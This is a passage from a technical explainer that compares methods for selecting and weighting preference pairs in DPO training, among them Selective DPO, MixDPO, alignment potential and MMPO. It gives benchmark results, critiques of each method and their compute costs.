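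Models learned the pairs in a very stable order. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, using four models of two to nine billion parameters and ten random subsets of the data for each. Pairs learned late in one run were mostly learned late in the others.

Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they used validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each pair's DPO loss under the model that hadn't seen it. Three random splits gave six trained models and three losses per pair, which they averaged. The correlation between average validation loss and average learned step was above 0.92 for each of the four models studied.

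The validation loss for a pair is −log sigmoid(u), where u is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The loss falls as u rises, from 2.13 at u = −2 to 0.69 at u = 0 and 0.13 at u = 2. Apart from the averaging, ranking pairs from lowest to highest validation loss is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest signed implicit reward gap.

### Leaving out the hardest half

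Gao and colleagues trained four SFT models on UltraFeedback and on a cleaner set of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. When they presented the pairs from easy to hard, performance declined once training reached the hard ones. Training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

Selective DPO trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easy to hard. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, length-controlled first and raw second.

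| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 4.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 / 13.1 | 19.1 / 15.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2 / 12.7 | 17.7 / 14.8 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 / 28.9 | 24.9 / 25.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16% is in percentage points of raw win rate. Correcting for length lowers the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, because Selective DPO favors longer answers. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using win rates on AlpacaEval 2's own prompts, although a different judge scored those answers.

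Pang and colleagues later tested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and most of its advantage disappeared. It raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 3.9% with Selective DPO and 5.1% with ordinary DPO.

### Too hard for the model, or wrongly labeled?

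Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their main evidence comes from training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data. The best share of the data to use, starting from the easiest pairs, was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. They found each figure by fitting a curve to win rates from ten runs and taking its peak. The best share clearly rises with model size, but the results cover only one model family and one small dataset.

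Wrong labels could also explain the performance drop. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B again. The drop remained, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But the result suggests only that most of the hardest pairs have correct labels. If 30% of those pairs had wrong labels, flipping every label would make the other 70% wrong, so the original errors could still cause much of the drop. Correcting only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores helped slightly, as the table shows, though the reward model may miss many errors.

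A stable learning order doesn't settle the question either, because a wrong label should be hard for every model to learn. The paper's examples are consistent with this. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response answers a simple question in the voice of a giggling small child. In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response has that childish style and the rejected response is the correct one-word answer. The pair is hard because its label contradicts the pattern in the easy pairs. Gao and colleagues consider two of the three hardest pairs mislabeled.

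Changing the learning rate did not prevent the drop, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch so that the model never switched abruptly from easy to hard ones. These results rule out the learning rate and the abrupt switch as explanations.

### Imitating the chosen response when the gap is small

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO handles difficult pairs badly, but they measure difficulty by the gap in ratings and keep the difficult pairs. They first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates rose with the size of the gap. The groups may also differ in the quality of their chosen responses, because on a scale of 1 to 10, a response can win by eight points only if it is rated at least 9.

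MixDPO sorts the pairs from the widest quality gap to the narrowest. It uses DPO until the gap falls below a threshold τ, then switches to SFT on the chosen responses. With τ at 0.5, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs go to SFT. Since most ratings seem to move in half-point steps, nearly all of these pairs are probably ties. If so, MixDPO would mainly stop the model from learning to prefer one response over another when the judge gave both the same score.

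| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 20.5 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. MixDPO did best on that benchmark for both models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score by almost four points. It also raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 19.5 with DPO to 29.5. Filtering by CHES did not help in these tests. Llama-3-8B scored 8.1 when Pang and colleagues kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2 when they kept half.

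To see what the SFT stage adds, Pang and colleagues finished the same sorted run in three ways: continuing with DPO on the difficult pairs, stopping before them, and switching to SFT. Switching to SFT gave the best length-controlled win rate, but the gain depends heavily on which pairs are used for SFT.

| Pairs trained with SFT | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO, random order) | 9.4 | 16.8 |
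| Gap under 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Gap under 1.0 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Gap under 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Using half of the data for SFT gave results barely better than no preference training, which suggests that the model learns something useful from DPO on pairs with gaps of 0.5 or 1. Alternatively, a long SFT stage at the end may erase what the model learned from DPO. SFT on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without any DPO, lowered Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 3.7 to 0.3.

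In another test, Pang and colleagues used the second-narrowest tenth of pairs for SFT and kept the narrowest tenth for DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7, slightly below ordinary DPO. This shows that errors in ranking the closest pairs could erase the whole gain, although they present it as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the ratings.

They also tried replacing the rating gap with embedding distance, treating the most similar pairs as the difficult ones. This scored 8.8, so routing pairs by similarity did not have the same effect as routing them by quality gap. The comparison is not quite fair, because the embedding version used a learning rate one-tenth as high.

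Training on easy pairs before hard ones, often called a curriculum, did better than random order in Pang and colleagues' experiments but made little difference in Gao and colleagues' once the hard pairs had been removed. Gao and colleagues also cite one earlier study that found no clear benefit from sorting preference data and another that found gains. Sorting may work partly as a mild filter. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate that shrinks toward the end of training, so the hardest pairs, which came last, produced the smallest updates.

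### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give nearly the opposite advice to Gao and colleagues. They compute the implicit reward gap of every pair with an existing DPO-trained model and its SFT version, then keep the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps. The gaps are signed, so pairs that the model orders wrongly are selected before pairs with gaps near zero. Selective DPO drops these kinds of pairs first.

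They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on four datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs used | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 16.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.6 |
| Tenth with the lowest implicit gaps | 17.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| Whole dataset | 17.8 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 18.7 |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth every time, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Skywork, even the random tenth did better than the whole dataset. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using less data, as it did when Deng and colleagues selected a tenth of UltraFeedback.

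Qi and colleagues justify their rule with the weight that DPO gives each pair, sigmoid(−u), where u is the gap under the model being trained. Among pairs that this model orders correctly, the weight is largest when the gap is near zero. But Qi and colleagues measure the gap with a different model. Under the model being trained, the gap is zero for every pair at the start. The formula also gives the most weight to pairs with large negative gaps, where wrong labels are most likely, and their rule selects these pairs first even though Qi and colleagues call them undesirable.

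The method had mixed results for reward models. Training on the selected tenth of the Skywork data instead of the whole dataset raised accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth scored 63.4% on reasoning, so the loss seems to come mainly from discarding 90% of the data. The selected pairs were also longer than average. Choosing the longest tenth gave about a quarter of the method's overall gain over random selection.

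Qi and colleagues report beating Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, but they describe it as using reward-model uncertainty, which it does not. Their comparison is therefore not good evidence about which rule is better. The two studies also measure difficulty with different models. A high validation loss means a pair conflicts with the rest of its own dataset, while a low gap under an outside model means the pair conflicts with what that model learned from other data.

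### Alignment potential

A small implicit gap has at least two possible causes. The model may not yet have learned a real difference, or there may be no difference to learn. In their paper on larger and smaller reward margins, Huang and colleagues separate these cases by comparing the implicit gap with a reward model's score:

alignment potential = |scored gap| − |implicit gap|

The value is high when the gap between the two responses is large under the reward model and almost zero under the language model. Four invented pairs for the paracetamol prompt show how this rule differs from the other two. A positive gap favors the response marked as chosen. For simplicity, all three rules use the same implicit gap.

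| Pair | Scored gap | Implicit gap | Alignment potential | Rank, Selective DPO | Rank, Qi and colleagues | Rank, alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grams over the ramble about headaches | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 grams over 9 grams | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 grams over another good answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A wrong answer over 4 grams (wrong label) | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

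Selective DPO and Qi and colleagues' rule rank the pairs in exactly opposite orders. A developer keeping only two pairs would drop the dangerous near miss under Selective DPO and keep the mislabeled pair under Qi and colleagues' rule. Ranking by alignment potential puts the near miss first and excludes both the mislabeled pair and the pair whose responses don't really differ.

The absolute values keep the mislabeled pair from being selected. Without them, its score would be 4 − (−3.5) = 7.5, the highest in the table. In Huang and colleagues' example, a reward model placed an incorrect answer 6.2 points ahead. That pair would score 11.7 without absolute values, but with them it scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, a correctly labeled pair that the language model had badly misjudged would get the same low score, even though it would be among the most useful.

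The pair's alignment potential also depends on whether the reward model detects the error. If it scored the 9-gram answer and the correct one only 0.3 apart, the alignment potential would fall from 4.8 to 0.1.

Huang and colleagues need an implicit gap before DPO training begins, when DPO's own implicit gap is always zero. They use the implicit reward from SimPO, which needs no reference model and equals β times a response's average log-probability per token. A small implicit gap then means only that the model assigns the two responses about the same average log-probability per token. Huang and colleagues also have to choose β. If it is close to zero, the rule simply selects pairs with large scored gaps, and if it is very large, the rule selects pairs with small implicit gaps.

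They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, mostly with SimPO, on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting by alignment potential, which combines the two gaps, also beat selecting by either gap alone. When they used alignment potential to pick 10,000 newly generated pairs for DPO on the Llama model, the win rate was 42.8%, compared with 40.0% when they picked by scored gap. Adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts instead gave 42.7%, so selecting by alignment potential had almost no advantage over adding ordinary prompts.

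Alignment potential could plausibly reconcile the two camps, since it favors uncertain pairs only when there is independent evidence for the label. But Huang and colleagues did not compare it with Selective DPO, which benefits from keeping pairs that the model finds easy. Alignment potential ranks many of those pairs low.

### Letting the loss use the size of the gap

A developer can also keep every pair and tell the loss how far apart the two responses are. Plain DPO ignores this information. The simplest change subtracts an offset γ from the lead u:

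loss = −log sigmoid(u − γ)

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to describe several existing methods. SimPO gives every pair the same offset, but a developer can instead use a larger offset for pairs with wider gaps. The developers of Llama 2 did this when training a reward model on human ratings, according to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024).

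Kim and colleagues propose a different loss, MMPO, which replaces the implied 100% preference for the chosen response with a target probability. If m is the gap in ratings, the target is p = sigmoid(γm), where γ is now a scaling factor, and

loss = −p log sigmoid(u) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−u)

The loss is lowest when u = γm, so training widens the lead until it reaches that value and narrows it if it goes higher. With γ at 1.1, the paper's setting for the larger models on UltraFeedback, a gap of 0.5 gives a target of 63% and a gap of 4 gives 99%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the lead, with the offset also set to 1.1 times the gap.

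| Rating gap | Current lead u | DPO | Offset | Soft target (MMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

For the small gap, MMPO's gradient starts at about a quarter of DPO's and reverses once the lead passes 0.55. MMPO amounts to label smoothing with a separate error rate for each pair, here 37% for the small gap and 1% for the large one. The offset, by contrast, makes the gradient larger than DPO's on every pair, including those whose labels are least reliable, so it probably needs a lower learning rate. The increase is larger for wide gaps than for small ones.

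Kim and colleagues evaluated their models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. When trained on UltraFeedback, Gemma-7B scored 7.53 with MMPO, 7.40 with DPO and 7.12 with uniform label smoothing. The gain over DPO was larger on SHP, where the gap is a difference in Reddit votes, and the score rose from 6.49 to 7.23. Because votes are a noisy measure of quality, Kim and colleagues used a smaller γ of 0.3 for SHP, which gives a two-vote lead a target of only 65%. The confidence of the MMPO model trained on UltraFeedback also matched its accuracy better on other preference datasets, with an average calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.20.

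The same study compared MMPO with dropping the close pairs.

| Gemma-7B trained with DPO on | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Gap above 0 | 6.93 | |
| Gap above 1 | 7.03 | 6.76 |
| Gap above 2 | 7.07 | 7.04 |
| Gap above 5 | | 7.08 |

Filtering helped on SHP, where a small gap is weak evidence about quality, and hurt on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback results are odd, however, because removing only the ties, 6% of the data, did more harm than removing 65% of it, and Pang and colleagues got better results by excluding what were probably ties from DPO. Differences of a few tenths may be partly due to chance, since Kim and colleagues also picked the version of each model that scored best on MT-Bench.

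For data without ratings, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the quality gap from embedding similarity, assuming that similar responses are close in quality. In UltraFeedback, they found that similarity tended to fall as the rating gap grew, though with wide variation. Pang and colleagues later found the reverse on the same dataset with a different embedding model, which supports their suspicion that the embedding model caused their result. Even with a good embedding model, the estimated gap between the 9-gram overdose and the correct dose would be very small, so training would treat the two answers as nearly equal in quality.

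Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, doesn't need ratings either. It sets each pair's offset from the model's current implicit gap, raising it for pairs with a large gap and lowering it for the rest of the batch, while a penalty keeps the offsets from varying too much. Added to SimPO, it raised length-controlled win rates by 1.1 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, 1.9 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three gains are small relative to a standard error of about 1.4 points. The method assumes that a small implicit gap signals an unreliable label. But a correctly labeled pair whose rejected response is a near miss can also have a small gap if the model hasn't learned it yet, and γ-PO would then weaken the training signal from that pair.

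### What each choice costs

Selective DPO needs the most preparation. Training six models on half the data takes as much computation as training on the whole dataset three times. Pang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for one full run on UltraFeedback with eight H100 GPUs, so training the six models would take about two hours. They list 20 minutes for Selective DPO, which can only cover computing the losses. Gao and colleagues found that a 3B model could rank pairs for a 7B model with only slightly worse results, which would reduce the computation needed.

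Qi and colleagues' rule requires four forward passes per pair, because both responses go through each of two existing models. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. Calculating alignment potential requires a reward model's scores and one forward pass per response. MixDPO and MMPO add almost no computation if the dataset already has ratings, but the developer has to tune a threshold or a scaling factor, and each attempt requires another training run.

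Filtering can also remove examples of a skill from the training data. Gao and colleagues show three correctly labeled pairs from around the 60% mark in difficulty, where Mistral-7B's performance began to decline. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of two long numbers, and the rejected response miscopies both before adding them. Another asks for a translation from Japanese to Filipino. A filter that keeps only the easiest half would remove such pairs.

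Selective DPO reduced accuracy in mathematics. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%. In Pang and colleagues' tests of the same base model, accuracy after MixDPO was 38.5%, the same as before preference training.

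Gap-aware losses can weaken a fine distinction without removing any pairs. If a judge rates the 9-gram answer only one point below the correct one, MMPO with γ at 1.1 trains the model toward a 75% preference for the correct answer and no further. That target would be sensible for a matter of taste, but it is far too weak for a dose. The developer should set the target from the known severity of the error rather than the judge's overall rating.

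The risk is greatest when a small set of near misses sits inside a large general dataset. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 edited pairs about the allergen rule to 20,000 ordinary pairs, then keeps the easiest half. If only 100 of the edited pairs remain, their share of the data falls from 4.8% to 1%. A general benchmark would probably not show the difference. The developer can exempt the edited pairs from the filter, since the edits already determine which response is better, or rank them separately. Either way, the developer needs a held-out test of the allergen rule as well as a general win rate.
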